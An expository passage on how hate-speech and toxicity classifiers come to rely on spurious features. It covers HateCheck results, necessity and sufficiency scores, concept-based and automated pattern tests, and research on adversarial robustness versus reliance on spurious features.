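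HateCheck has 29 functional tests, each of which checks how a classifier handles one kind of sentence. Eighteen cover forms of hate, such as threats and slurs, and 11 cover harmless sentences that resemble hate. The researchers wrote each harmless sentence by changing a hateful one as little as possible, for example by turning "I hate immigrants" into "I love immigrants". Most sentences come from templates that they filled in with each of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators labelled every sentence. If fewer than four agreed with a sentence's intended label, the researchers dropped it and every other sentence from the same template, which left 3,728 sentences.

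In December 2020 and January 2021 they tested four classifiers. Two were BERT models that they had fine-tuned on the Davidson and Founta collections of labelled tweets. The other two were Perspective's identity attack score and SiftNinja, a commercial filter. The table gives the percentage of sentences that each classified correctly in some of the tests.

| Test | Correct label | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
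|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong dislike: "I hate [group]" | Hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Positive statement: "I love [group]" | Harmless | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 |
| Neutral mention: "I live with two [group]" | Harmless | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Negated hate: "No [group] deserves to die" | Harmless | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | Harmless | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
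| Reclaimed slurs | Harmless | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Hate with swearing | Hateful | 82.9 | 72.9 | 100.0 | 1.4 |
| Swearing that attacks no group | Harmless | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |

The results are informative only in pairs. SiftNinja handled every neutral mention correctly but missed 92% of the sentences expressing strong dislike, so its perfect score reflects how rarely it flagged anything. The Davidson classifier flagged 89% of the sentences expressing hatred of a group and 78% of those expressing affection, so its output depended little on which of the two the writer expressed. Both BERT models and Perspective distinguished hateful swearing from harmless swearing, so they did not rely on swear words alone.

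The templates are identical for all seven groups except for the group's name, so they also show whether the name affects the verdict. The Davidson classifier was right on 34.9% of the sentences about women and on 69% to 74% of the same sentences about each of the other six groups, a difference caused by the name. Perspective was right on about 80% for every group.

HateCheck can reveal a classifier's weaknesses, but passing one of its tests shows only that the classifier lacks the weakness tested. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend using HateCheck in addition to tests on real posts. HateCheck also can't identify the cause of a failure, which may be the training data or the model's design. The two BERT models have the same design but failed on different groups, which suggests that the training data matter a great deal.

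### How recent models score

Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, ran HateCheck on newer systems and reported macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless sentences. Flagging nothing would score 0.24 on HateCheck, and flagging everything would score 0.41. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 0.976 and its GPT-5.6 Luna 0.974. Jev, a cheaper commercial model that chooses among answers the user supplies, scored 0.960, and CoPE, an open model trained to apply written policies, scored 0.936.

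Small classifiers trained in the standard way still do badly on HateCheck. DistilBERT scored at least 0.80 on test posts from the same dataset it was trained on. On HateCheck, it scored 0.273 after training on comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, and 0.334 after training on posts from Twitter and Gab. Flagging everything would score higher than either. It reached 0.845 only after training on texts that people had written to fool classifiers.

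The best models clearly don't follow a rule as crude as flagging every mention of a group. But their instructions said that counter-speech, negated hate and reclaimed slurs are not hateful, which covers several of HateCheck's hardest tests. Removing that definition hardly changed Jev's score, but the researchers did not test the GPT models without it. HateCheck has also been public for years, so newer models may have been trained on its sentences.

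HateCheck's sentences average nine words and have clear labels, unlike much of what people post. On the Twitter and Gab posts, GPT-6 Sol scored 0.776. GPT-5.6 Luna caught 94% of the hateful posts, but only 49% of its flags were correct according to the annotators. The annotators may have applied a different standard from the one in the model's instructions, so the lower scores don't prove that either model relied on spurious features. They do show that a near-perfect HateCheck score doesn't reliably predict how many flags on real posts will be right.

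### Necessity and sufficiency

HateCheck tests classifiers in situations that its own designers anticipated. Balkır and colleagues wanted to measure how each word in any flagged sentence affects the classifier's verdict. They used the same two probabilities as Joshi and colleagues, necessity and sufficiency, but with the classifier's verdict in place of the correct label. Necessity is the chance that replacing a word changes the verdict, and sufficiency is the chance that inserting it produces the verdict. For a good hate speech classifier, the word "women" in "I hate women" should have fairly high necessity and low sufficiency.

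To estimate necessity, Balkır and colleagues blank out random sets of words that include "women" and have a language model fill each gap with a phrase of one to seven words. This produces sentences such as "I hate surprises". The necessity score is the share of new sentences that the classifier no longer flags, with more weight given to sentences in which fewer words changed. To estimate sufficiency, they keep "women" and replace other words. They make about 100 such edits for each word they test.

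The gap-filling model was trained only on harmless text. A model trained on all comments might fill the gaps around "Muslims" with something hateful. The classifier would then be right to flag the sentence, and the word would wrongly appear sufficient to trigger the flag. The new sentences are not always fluent, but a developer can read them and decide whether to trust the score.

The table compares each word's sufficiency, measured on hateful sentences, with how often the classifier flagged HateCheck's 45 harmless sentences about that group. Vidgen is a dataset of Reddit posts.

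| Training labels | "Women": sufficiency | Harmless sentences flagged | "Muslims": sufficiency | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 22% |
| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 78% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 96% |

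Across the 12 combinations, false flags rise almost in step with sufficiency. The scores therefore predict errors on harmless sentences that were not used to calculate them, although both sets of sentences come from HateCheck and cover only two groups.

Low necessity predicts a different error, in which the classifier flags insults aimed at objects. The Founta abuse classifier had the lowest average necessity for the two group names, and it flagged 37% of such insults, which included "I really can't stand cauliflower". The Vidgen hate classifier had necessity scores of 0.96 and 0.97 for the names and flagged none of the insults.

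These results also show how overall accuracy can mislead. Most HateCheck sentences are hateful, so a classifier that flags nearly anything about Muslims will get most of the sentences about them right. In Röttger and colleagues' tests, the BERT model trained on Founta's hate labels got 74% of the sentences about Muslims right and 52% of those about women, which could suggest that it served Muslims better. But Balkır and colleagues' classifier, trained on the same labels, flagged 78% of harmless sentences about Muslims and only one of the 45 harmless sentences about women.

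### Features larger than a word

Some features can't be tested by replacing a word, because they take too many forms. One example is describing a group with words of disgust or anger. This feature is relevant to moderation because such descriptions are often attacks, but it isn't sufficient for a violation, because people also use these words to object to an attack or to describe discrimination they have faced.

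Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, examined this feature in three publicly available RoBERTa classifiers, named after their training data: Jigsaw, Civil Comments and TweetEval. They first took HateCheck sentences that call a group something like "disgusting" and an equal number that tell someone to stop saying such things. They measured accuracy at every threshold and subtracted the average from 1. A classifier that gave both kinds of sentence the same scores would be right half the time at any threshold, for a result of 0.50. TweetEval scored 0.50, and Civil Comments and Jigsaw did only slightly better, at 0.41 and 0.40.

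That test needs labelled sentences of both kinds. Their alternative needs only a list of words that express the concept, and it works on the classifier's internal representation, the list of numbers that the network computes for each text:

1. They generate sentences such as "women are" followed by a word of anger or disgust, and collect random tweets for comparison.
2. They train a simple linear classifier to separate the representations of the two sets. The direction $v$, perpendicular to the boundary it draws, points towards the concept.
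3. They take 2,000 ordinary tweets and calculate how the abuse score would respond if each tweet's representation moved slightly in that direction. For a tweet $x$ with representation $r(x)$ and abuse score $h(r(x))$, this sensitivity is

$$S_v(x) = \nabla h(r(x)) \cdot v.$$

The share of tweets with a positive $S_v(x)$ shows whether the classifier associates the concept with abuse. The strength of the association is measured by the sum of the positive values divided by the number of tweets. The process is repeated for many versions of $v$, each from a different sample of examples, and the results are compared with those for random concepts.

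Step 2 alone would be a probe, which shows that the representation contains information about a feature. A classifier can encode a feature without using it, so only step 3 provides evidence about whether the classifier relies on it.

For TweetEval, moving towards the concept raised the abuse score of every tweet, and the average strength was 0.15, compared with 0.01 for random concepts. The other two classifiers had strengths of 0.05 or less. The method therefore identified the same classifier as the labelled sentences had.

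The agreement was weaker in a second experiment, which used groups such as teachers and doctors. On labelled sentences with words of anger, the Civil Comments classifier did nearly as badly as the TweetEval classifier (0.35 and 0.36). But its concept strength was only 0.02, compared with 0.17 for TweetEval, so the method missed a problem that showed up on the labelled sentences.

One possible reason is that the method assumes a concept corresponds to a single direction, which may not be true of every classifier. Moving a representation may also produce values that no real text would produce. Nejadgholi and colleagues recommend their scores only for comparing classifiers and warn that a low score doesn't mean a classifier is free of flaws.

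### Finding features automatically

All of these tests require someone to name the feature first. *UNMASK* automates this step and then tests whether the classifier uses the features found. First, GPT-4o reads 5,000 training comments in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes recurring surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any comment, for example by checking for "idiot" or "stupid". Because each pattern is code, the same definition applies at every later stage.

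On CivilComments, GPT-4o proposed 1,695 patterns. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether each pattern's code matched its description, and GPT-4o rewrote faulty lines. The researchers then removed duplicates and code that still failed, which left 223 patterns.

*UNMASK* then filters the patterns statistically. For each pattern, it calculates the odds ratio, which is the odds of a label among comments with the pattern divided by the odds among comments without it. In the worked example with the religion's name, the odds of toxicity were 600 to 400 with the name and 900 to 8,100 without, so the odds ratio was 1.5 / 0.111 = 13.5. A pattern passes if its odds ratio is at least 1.5 and statistically significant after correcting for the number of patterns tested. It must then pass again on comments the first test didn't use, which removes many coincidences. *UNMASK* selects ten of the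 remaining patterns that differ from one another and score well on odds ratio, precision and frequency.

Six of the ten contained identity terms, and together they covered all of the eight groups annotated in *WILDS* except men and women, although the method did not use those annotations. A simpler search, which ranked single words by their association with toxicity, found only insults in its top ten.

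The patterns so far describe only the data, so the next stage tests them on a trained classifier. It checks whether the classifier flags harmless comments that contain a pattern more often than comments without it. All ten patterns passed for both BERT and RoBERTa. This test still compares error rates, so it has the same weakness as the comparison between comments that mention Islam and those that do not.

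In the decisive stage, GPT-4o rewrites each comment to remove the pattern while keeping the comment's correct label. It is told not to simply swap in a synonym. The pattern's code then checks that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B judges whether the label is still correct. Failed edits go back to GPT-4o with feedback. A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted CivilComments edits, five for each pattern, and found that 49 had kept their label.

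The classifier then scores each original comment $x$ and its edited version $x'$:

$$\Delta p = p(\text{toxic} \mid x') - p(\text{toxic} \mid x).$$

Each comment is compared with itself, so differences between comments can't explain the result. *UNMASK* counts a pattern as used if the average probability falls by more than three percentage points and a paired statistical test gives a p-value below 0.01.

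### What removing the patterns changed

Both classifiers used all ten patterns. The table gives the average change in the predicted probability of toxicity, in percentage points. The BERT figures come from one of three training runs, and the other two gave similar results.

| Pattern removed | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Derogatory terms, such as "idiot" | −66.8 | −65.6 |
| Names of ethnic, religious or racial groups | −52.1 | −51.0 |
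| Terms about racism or supremacy | −49.5 | −49.2 |
| Sexual orientation terms | −49.4 | −47.6 |
| Racial or ethnic identifiers | −48.5 | −47.8 |
| Social issues, such as racism and sexism | −48.3 | −48.4 |
| Mentions of race or ethnicity | −46.3 | −45.2 |
| Religious keywords | −43.0 | −42.6 |
| Frequent use of "you" | −39.7 | −40.1 |
| Interjections | −24.3 | −28.4 |

Removing racial or religious terms cut the predicted probability by roughly 43 to 52 points, even though the edits were meant to leave the label unchanged. Comments whose probability fell by 52 points on average must have started at an average of at least 52%, because a probability can't fall below zero. The result therefore doesn't show that adding "Muslim" to an ordinary comment would raise its probability by 50 points.

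The patterns also overlap. Four of them include the words "black" and "white", and when a comment contained several patterns, GPT-4o tried to remove them all at once. *UNMASK* therefore treats each figure as an upper bound on that pattern's own effect. In a stricter test on BERT, the researchers removed one pattern and kept the others. Nine patterns still had a significant effect, but interjections did not. Even then, an edit may change the tone or length of a comment along with the pattern.

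Derogatory terms have the largest effect, and they are arguably a core feature under a rule against attacking people. The test shows that a classifier uses a pattern, but whether the pattern is spurious depends on the rule. An edit that keeps a comment's label may also make the comment less toxic. If nine of ten raters would call the original toxic but only six would say the same of the edited version, part of the fall in its score is correct.

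The same method shows that a classifier need not rely on a feature that correlates strongly with a label. *UNMASK* applied the method to MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, was a word like "always" in the first sentence and one like "never" in the second, which predicts contradiction. This pattern failed the test for both classifiers, but only 27 edited pairs were available. The average fall for BERT was 7.4 points, close to the 7.9 points for a more common negation pattern that passed with 421 pairs, so BERT may well use the rarer pattern too.

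Three other contradiction patterns in the same dataset provide better evidence. BERT relied on them in all three training runs, and RoBERTa in none. The data and the edits were the same for both models, so correlations in the data can't explain the difference.

On film reviews, *UNMASK* found words such as "terrible" and "excellent" with an average odds ratio of around 5. It had enough examples to test eight patterns in one dataset and five in another, and BERT used none of them as a shortcut. Removing them while preserving the reviewer's opinion changed the predicted probability by an average of 0.67 points in the first dataset and 0.26 points in the second, so the classifier evidently predicted the opinion from the rest of the text.

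The researchers expected this, because such words express what the classifier is supposed to detect. That can't be the whole explanation, since "idiot" has a similar relation to toxicity and removing derogatory terms had the largest effect. Another possible explanation is that reviews usually express an opinion several times, while a short comment may contain a single insult. Removing a feature tests whether it is necessary, so the test can miss a feature that is sufficient on its own if other parts of the text support the same prediction. The sentiment result also comes from one training run of one model.

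The method can find only features that someone can write as a rule about the text. A line of code can check for "football" or count how often "you" appears, but it can't reliably recognise a dialect, a formal style or an unfamiliar topic. A classifier could still rely on one of these features even if it relied on none of the patterns *UNMASK* found.

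## Why robust features and core features are different things

A classifier that relies on the word "Muslims" makes mistakes even when no one tampers with a post. Other mistakes happen because someone does, for example by misspelling a threat so that people understand it but the classifier misses it. A change that alters the classifier's verdict but not the meaning for a human reader is called an adversarial perturbation. A classifier is adversarially robust if its verdict stays correct under every change in an allowed set, such as all replacements of a word with a synonym.

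Some features are relevant to the rule but easy to tamper with, while others are irrelevant but very hard to tamper with. Mistakes caused by tampering therefore don't always come from spurious features. Training that protects a classifier against tampering can leave its reliance on spurious features unchanged, and sometimes increases it.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave definitions that later papers have adopted. They write the label $y$ as $+1$ or $-1$. In moderation, $+1$ can stand for a post that breaks the rule and $-1$ for one that doesn't. A feature $f$ is any function that turns an input $x$ into a number, rescaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. For some $\rho > 0$, a feature is $\rho$-useful if

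$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho.$$

The left side of the formula is the feature's correlation with the label. The rule does not appear in the formula, so a spurious feature can be as useful as a core one.

Now suppose an adversary may change each input $x$ by any $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta(x)$. For some $\gamma > 0$, a feature is $\gamma$-robustly useful if

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

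The infimum is the worst value the adversary can produce for that input. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, describes this quantity as the feature's correlation with the label under attack. A useful, non-robust feature correlates with the label on unmodified inputs, but the adversary can make that correlation negative.

For example, take a set of posts in which half contain a threat, and a feature that is $+1$ if a post contains the exact wording of a known threat and $-1$ otherwise. Suppose it agrees with the label 90% of the time, among threats and harmless posts alike. Its usefulness is

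$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8.$$

If an adversary can set the feature at will in 20% of posts, chosen independently of whether the feature was right, the correlation falls to

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times (-1) = 0.44.$$

The feature is robustly useful as long as the adversary can set it in fewer than about 44% of posts, the point at which its correlation with the label reaches zero. If the adversary can set it in every post, the correlation is $-1$ and the feature is non-robust. So the same feature can be robust or non-robust, depending on what the adversary can do.

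The definition also lets the adversary make harmless posts look like threats, which few users want to do. If only the people who post threats tamper with their posts, and all of them succeed, the correlation is $0.5 \times (-1) + 0.5 \times 0.8 = -0.1$, which is enough to make this feature non-robust.

Standard training favours any useful feature, whether or not an adversary could reverse it. Adversarial training instead minimises the loss after the worst allowed change to each training example:

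$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

This loss penalises a feature that the adversary can reverse, but it still doesn't depend on whether the feature is relevant to the rule.

### Two experiments on images

Ilyas and colleagues tested their account on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, such as dogs and planes. Adversaries can fool standard image models with pixel changes too small for people to notice, and the researchers wanted to know whether those changes affect real features of the data.

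For one experiment, they built a training set that contained, as far as possible, only robust features. They started with a model made robust by adversarial training. For each original photograph, say of a dog, they took a random image and adjusted its pixels until the robust model's last internal layer responded to it as it did to the dog. They then labelled the adjusted image "dog". Any feature that the robust model ignored still came from the random image, so it didn't predict the label. A new model given only standard training on these images classified ordinary photographs well and also resisted many attacks. When they repeated the process starting from a non-robust model, the new model was accurate but had almost no resistance. Vulnerability therefore depends on the features in the data as well as on the training method.

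For the other experiment, they built a training set in which only non-robust features were helpful. They chose a target class for each photograph, changed the photograph very slightly so that a standard model assigned it to that class, and relabelled it as that class. To a person, the photographs looked mislabelled, with dogs labelled as planes, for example. In one version, the target class was random, so the visible content of a photograph did not predict its label. In another, every photograph from a given class received the same wrong label, so a model that learned from the visible content would get ordinary photographs wrong.

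| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary test photographs |
|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% |
| Slightly changed, random wrong labels | 63.3% |
| Slightly changed, same wrong label for each class | 43.7% |

Models trained only on photographs that looked mislabelled scored far above the 10% expected from guessing, so the tiny changes to those photographs must have contained information that also predicts the class of ordinary photographs. This shows that CIFAR-10 contains useful, non-robust features and that standard training picks them up even when more visible features point to a different class. Ilyas and colleagues note that other causes remain possible, so some adversarial perturbations may not work by changing such features.

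Their account also explains why a perturbation designed for one model often fools another. Two models trained on similar data are likely to learn similar non-robust features. Of the five model designs the researchers compared, those that learned most from the seemingly mislabelled photographs were also fooled most often by perturbations made for the original model. If moderation classifiers behave the same way, a platform that switches between vendors that trained on similar comments may keep the same weakness.

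### Perturbations that use no real feature

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some perturbations have a different cause. Nakkiran searched for perturbations that fool one CIFAR-10 model without affecting ten others trained on the same photographs. These perturbations fooled the chosen model 98.6% of the time but a newly trained model only 0.8% of the time. Perturbations made by a standard method fooled the new model 52.1% of the time.

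Nakkiran then repeated the experiment in which all images of a class receive the same wrong label. When trained with standard perturbations, the new model scored 23.7% on ordinary photographs, but with the non-transferring ones it scored only 2.5%, because it had learned from the visible content and gave the wrong labels it had been taught. The non-transferring perturbations used a quirk of one trained model and evidently contained nothing that helps to recognise the target class.

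In another demonstration, the task was to tell nearly all-black images from nearly all-white ones. A simple rule can do this even if an adversary changes every pixel by almost half of the range between black and white. But Nakkiran mislabeled 10% of the training images and trained a network until it fitted almost all of them, errors included. A change about a ninetieth as large then reversed nearly all of the network's predictions. The data had no weak feature to learn, so the vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels. This matters for moderation because annotators disagree about many comments, and a large network can fit their mistakes too.

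Nakkiran also calls the definition of a non-robust feature "vacuous", because every dataset has non-robust features under it. For any robust feature, there is another function that gives the same value on all of the data but that an adversary can reverse. For example, the features "threatens someone" and "contains a threat in one of the spellings found in the data" may agree on every post collected, but only the second changes when a user invents a new spelling. Since the data alone can't show whether a classifier has learned a robust feature, finding out requires testing it on changed posts.

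Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial perturbations use real features. They mainly argued that fixing a model's bugs won't remove its vulnerability as long as it also relies on useful, non-robust features. They added that Nakkiran's result supports the link they had drawn, since the perturbations that did not transfer to other models were also the ones a new model learned nothing from.

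Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimated how common each cause is. For each model they attacked, they trained four copies that differed only in their random starting point. If a perturbation also changed the copies' outputs, they counted it as altering a real feature. If their outputs hardly changed, they called it an "adversarial bug". For a standard CIFAR-10 model, the table gives the share of successful attacks that changed the copies' outputs by less than a tenth of the typical difference between two photographs from the relevant classes.

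| Largest change to a pixel | Model's accuracy under attack | Attacks that hardly affected the copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Most of the smallest successful perturbations were therefore bugs, while nearly all of the largest ones changed features that the copies had also learned. The one-tenth cut-off is arbitrary, and Crawford and colleagues say that the two types probably lie on a continuum. The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a model to be less sensitive to small changes in its own parameters, reduced the share of bugs at the smallest perturbation size from 64.3% to 27.8%, but it did not make the model's real features any harder to change.

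Crawford and colleagues also repeated the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues. Training on seemingly mislabelled photographs again taught models to classify ordinary ones, with 62.0% accuracy when the labels were random and 33.4% when they were fixed. A model trained on the dataset of supposedly robust features was less robust than an adversarially trained one. With changes of up to 3/255, it kept 42.2% accuracy, compared with 3.7% for the standard model and 83.2% after adversarial training. With changes of up to 8/255, its accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training. Most of the attacks at that size changed real features, so the model had learned non-robust features from a dataset meant to exclude them. Crawford and colleagues conclude that a dataset can't fully determine which features a model will use.

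A rival explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and a small change to one can disturb others. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that this is a major cause of adversarial vulnerability, and perhaps the main one. In toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. In a full-sized image network, they showed only that adversarial training affects superposition, which leaves open whether superposition makes such networks vulnerable.

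### Two separate questions about a feature

Whether a feature is core depends on the moderation rule, while whether it is robust depends on what an adversary can change. The table gives an example of each combination under a rule against threatening people, when the adversary may reword a post in any way that preserves its meaning.

| | Robust | Non-robust |
|---|---|---|
| **Core** | Whether the post threatens someone | The exact spelling of the threat |
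| **Spurious** | The topic of the post, such as football | The length of the post |

The exact spelling of a threat is evidence of a violation, but a user can change it and still make the threat. A post's topic is irrelevant to the rule, but a user who wants to discuss football can't remove it without writing a different post. Wiegand and colleagues' classifier relied on features tied to topic and wrongly flagged tweets about football. A search for adversarial perturbations could miss this problem entirely, because rewording a tweet without changing its topic would not show that the topic had caused the flag.

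The two types of reliance also harm different people. A classifier that relies on the spelling of threats harms the people threatened, because posters can change the spelling to avoid being flagged. If it relies on topic, it flags people who have done nothing wrong. Relying on length can cause both problems, since honest users write short comments and abusive users can pad theirs.

Whether a feature is robust can depend on which edits the adversary is allowed to make. Length is robust if the adversary may only replace letters. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) names dialect markers among the spurious cues that text classifiers often exploit. A writer can easily replace one dialect word, but a dialect that shows in the grammar of a whole post will survive a few substitutions. It becomes non-robust if the whole post may be reworded, although asking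 Black speakers to reword their posts to avoid false flags is not a solution.

Experiments on images suggest that features that are both core and non-robust are common. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) asked whether non-robust features are accidents of a dataset or small parts of meaningful patterns, as whiskers are part of a cat. They trained a model on photographs, each with a small perturbation and a fixed wrong label, so that only non-robust features could help it classify ordinary images. They then tested it on images built to preserve only the features a robust model uses. If its non-robust features had been unrelated to the meaningful patterns, it should have scored below chance. It scored between 22% and 24% on a nine-class set of photographs, about twice the chance rate of 11%, and between 11% and 14% on CIFAR-10, slightly above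 the chance rate of 10%. At least some non-robust features therefore belong to patterns that people would consider relevant, and removing all non-robust features would discard real evidence.

Protection against tampering can favour a spurious feature. Suppose the exact spelling of threats has a usefulness of 0.8, as before, and the topic agrees with the label 70% of the time, which gives it a usefulness of 0.4. Without an adversary, spelling is more useful. If the adversary can change the spelling in 30% of posts, its usefulness falls to $0.7 \times 0.8 - 0.3 = 0.26$, while the topic, which the adversary can't change, stays at 0.4. Adversarial training would then reward reliance on the topic, even though its usefulness would be zero on a forum where topic and threats are unrelated.

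### How adversarial training can increase spurious reliance

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, proved that making a linear model more adversarially robust can make it less distributionally robust. A distributionally robust model stays accurate when the data change, particularly when a spurious feature stops predicting the label. Many researchers had assumed that adversarial vulnerability comes from spurious features, so fixing one problem would help with the other.

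In their model, an input $X$ consists of several numerical features, some core and some spurious, and follows a normal distribution. The output to predict is

$$Y = \langle X, \theta^{\text{opt}} \rangle + W,$$

where $\langle X, \theta^{\text{opt}} \rangle$ is a weighted sum of the features and $W$ is random noise. The ideal weights $\theta^{\text{opt}}$ are zero for every spurious feature. As in Bombari and Mondelli's definition, spurious features add nothing for anyone who knows the core ones, so standard training with enough data finds $\theta^{\text{opt}}$.

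Adversarial training chooses the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$L_{p,\epsilon}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \big(Y - \langle X+\delta, \theta\rangle\big)^2\Big].$$

The adversary may add any $\delta$ whose size, measured by the $\ell_p$ norm, is at most the budget $\epsilon$. The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the changes to all features, the $\ell_2$ norm is the ordinary length of the change, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single feature.

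The change $\delta$ shifts the prediction by $\langle \delta, \theta \rangle$, and the largest shift the adversary can achieve is $\epsilon\|\theta\|_q$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The adversary always shifts the prediction away from the truth, so the worst squared error for one input is

$$\big(|Y - \langle X, \theta\rangle| + \epsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2.$$

Averaging over normally distributed data gives the theorem:

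$$L_{p,\epsilon}(\theta) = c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \big(c_1 \sigma_\theta + \epsilon \|\theta\|_q\big)^2,$$

where $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the ordinary average squared error, $c_1 = \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ and $c_2 = 1 - c_1^2 \approx 0.36$. Adversarial training therefore balances ordinary error against the size of the weights, much as regularisation does.

The simplest case has one core feature and one spurious feature that always equals it in untouched data. A model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature or a weight of 0.5 on each. Both options give the same predictions on untouched data, but an adversary can attack them in different ways.

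| Limit on the adversary | Largest shift, core feature only | Largest shift, weight split equally |
|---|---|---|
| Total change ($\ell_1$) | $\epsilon$ | $0.50\,\epsilon$ |
| Length of the change ($\ell_2$) | $\epsilon$ | $0.71\,\epsilon$ |
| Largest single change ($\ell_\infty$) | $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ |

Under the first two limits, the adversary has to divide a fixed budget between the features, so using the spurious feature makes the model harder to fool. The $\ell_\infty$ limit lets the adversary change both features by the full $\epsilon$, so splitting the weight between them does not make the model harder to fool.

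That changes if the spurious feature has a larger scale. If its values are always three times those of the core feature, a weight of one third on the spurious feature alone gives the same predictions, and the largest shift under the $\ell_\infty$ limit falls to $0.33\,\epsilon$. The shift is smaller because the same $\epsilon$ disturbs a feature with large values proportionally less. When the spurious feature is an imperfect copy, relying on it raises the ordinary error but reduces the shift, so the model uses it more as $\epsilon$ grows.

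Moayeri and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with two core and three spurious features. Under the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ limits, the spurious features' share of the squared weights rose with the adversary's budget. Under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, it rose only when the researchers increased the scale of the spurious features. After they weakened the correlation between spurious and core features, models that used all five features lost more accuracy than models restricted to the core ones.

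### The test on twenty image models

The theorem assumes that core and spurious features are separate parts of the input, which is roughly true of an object and its background. Moayeri and colleagues therefore tested whether adversarial training makes image models depend more on backgrounds. They adversarially trained twenty models, covering two network sizes, the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ limits, and five budgets for each limit. They compared these with two models with standard training. All the models learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

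One test pasted objects onto new backgrounds, taken from other photographs of the same class or from random classes. The drop in accuracy from same-class to random backgrounds measures how much a model depends on a typical background. This drop was larger in nine of the ten $\ell_2$ models and five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ models than in the standard models. For the larger network with the biggest $\ell_2$ budget, random backgrounds cut accuracy by 18.9% relative to typical ones, compared with 9.7% after standard training.

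In Waterbirds, a set of artificial images, 95% of the training images show water birds over water or land birds over land. The researchers retrained only the final layer of each model on this set. All ten $\ell_2$ models and six of the ten $\ell_\infty$ models had a larger accuracy gap between images with usual and unusual backgrounds than the standard models did.

Adversarial training also lowers ordinary accuracy, which could explain poor results on almost any test. With the larger network and the biggest $\ell_2$ budget, ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.8% to 56.1%. The researchers therefore compared results on two more sets of photographs. On one with added noise and blur, which affect objects and backgrounds alike, accuracy fell in proportion to ImageNet accuracy. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds, it fell more than proportionally.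 This extra loss appeared only where the usual correlations no longer held, which fits the theory. But ObjectNet also changes viewpoint and rotation, so backgrounds may account for only part of the extra loss.

The remaining two tests added noise to different parts of the image. Models trained with larger $\ell_2$ budgets were less sensitive to noise on the object relative to noise on the background. The $\ell_\infty$ models showed this pattern in one dataset but not in the other, where a thousand classes and more varied photographs probably weakened background cues. Overall, the evidence for a trade-off is strong for $\ell_2$ training and mixed for $\ell_\infty$ training.

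A further experiment tested whether a spurious feature could make a model more robust. The researchers tinted most CIFAR-10 images from five classes red and most from the other five green, and kept the same pattern in the test images. The more reliably the tint predicted the class, the more accurate the model was under attack. The benefit under attack was up to four times the benefit on unattacked images. The tint is probably a spurious, robust feature, because it changes every pixel by more than a typical attack can undo. A developer who measured only accuracy under attack would conclude that the tint had improved the model.

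### When perturbations reduce spurious reliance

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found conditions under which perturbations have the opposite effect. They studied a classifier with two features. The core feature always corresponds to the label, and the spurious one matches it in a share $\zeta$ of the training data. Each feature also has a separability,

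$$m = \mu^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}\mu,$$

where $\mu$ and $-\mu$ are the average values of the feature for its two types of example and $\Sigma$ describes the spread around them. The larger $m$ is, the easier the two types are to tell apart.

Repeated adversarial training is hard to analyse, so the study simplified the process. It found the best linear classifier for the original data, perturbed the training examples once to mislead that classifier, and found the best classifier for the perturbed examples. It then compared the two classifiers on unperturbed data in which the spurious feature no longer predicted the label.

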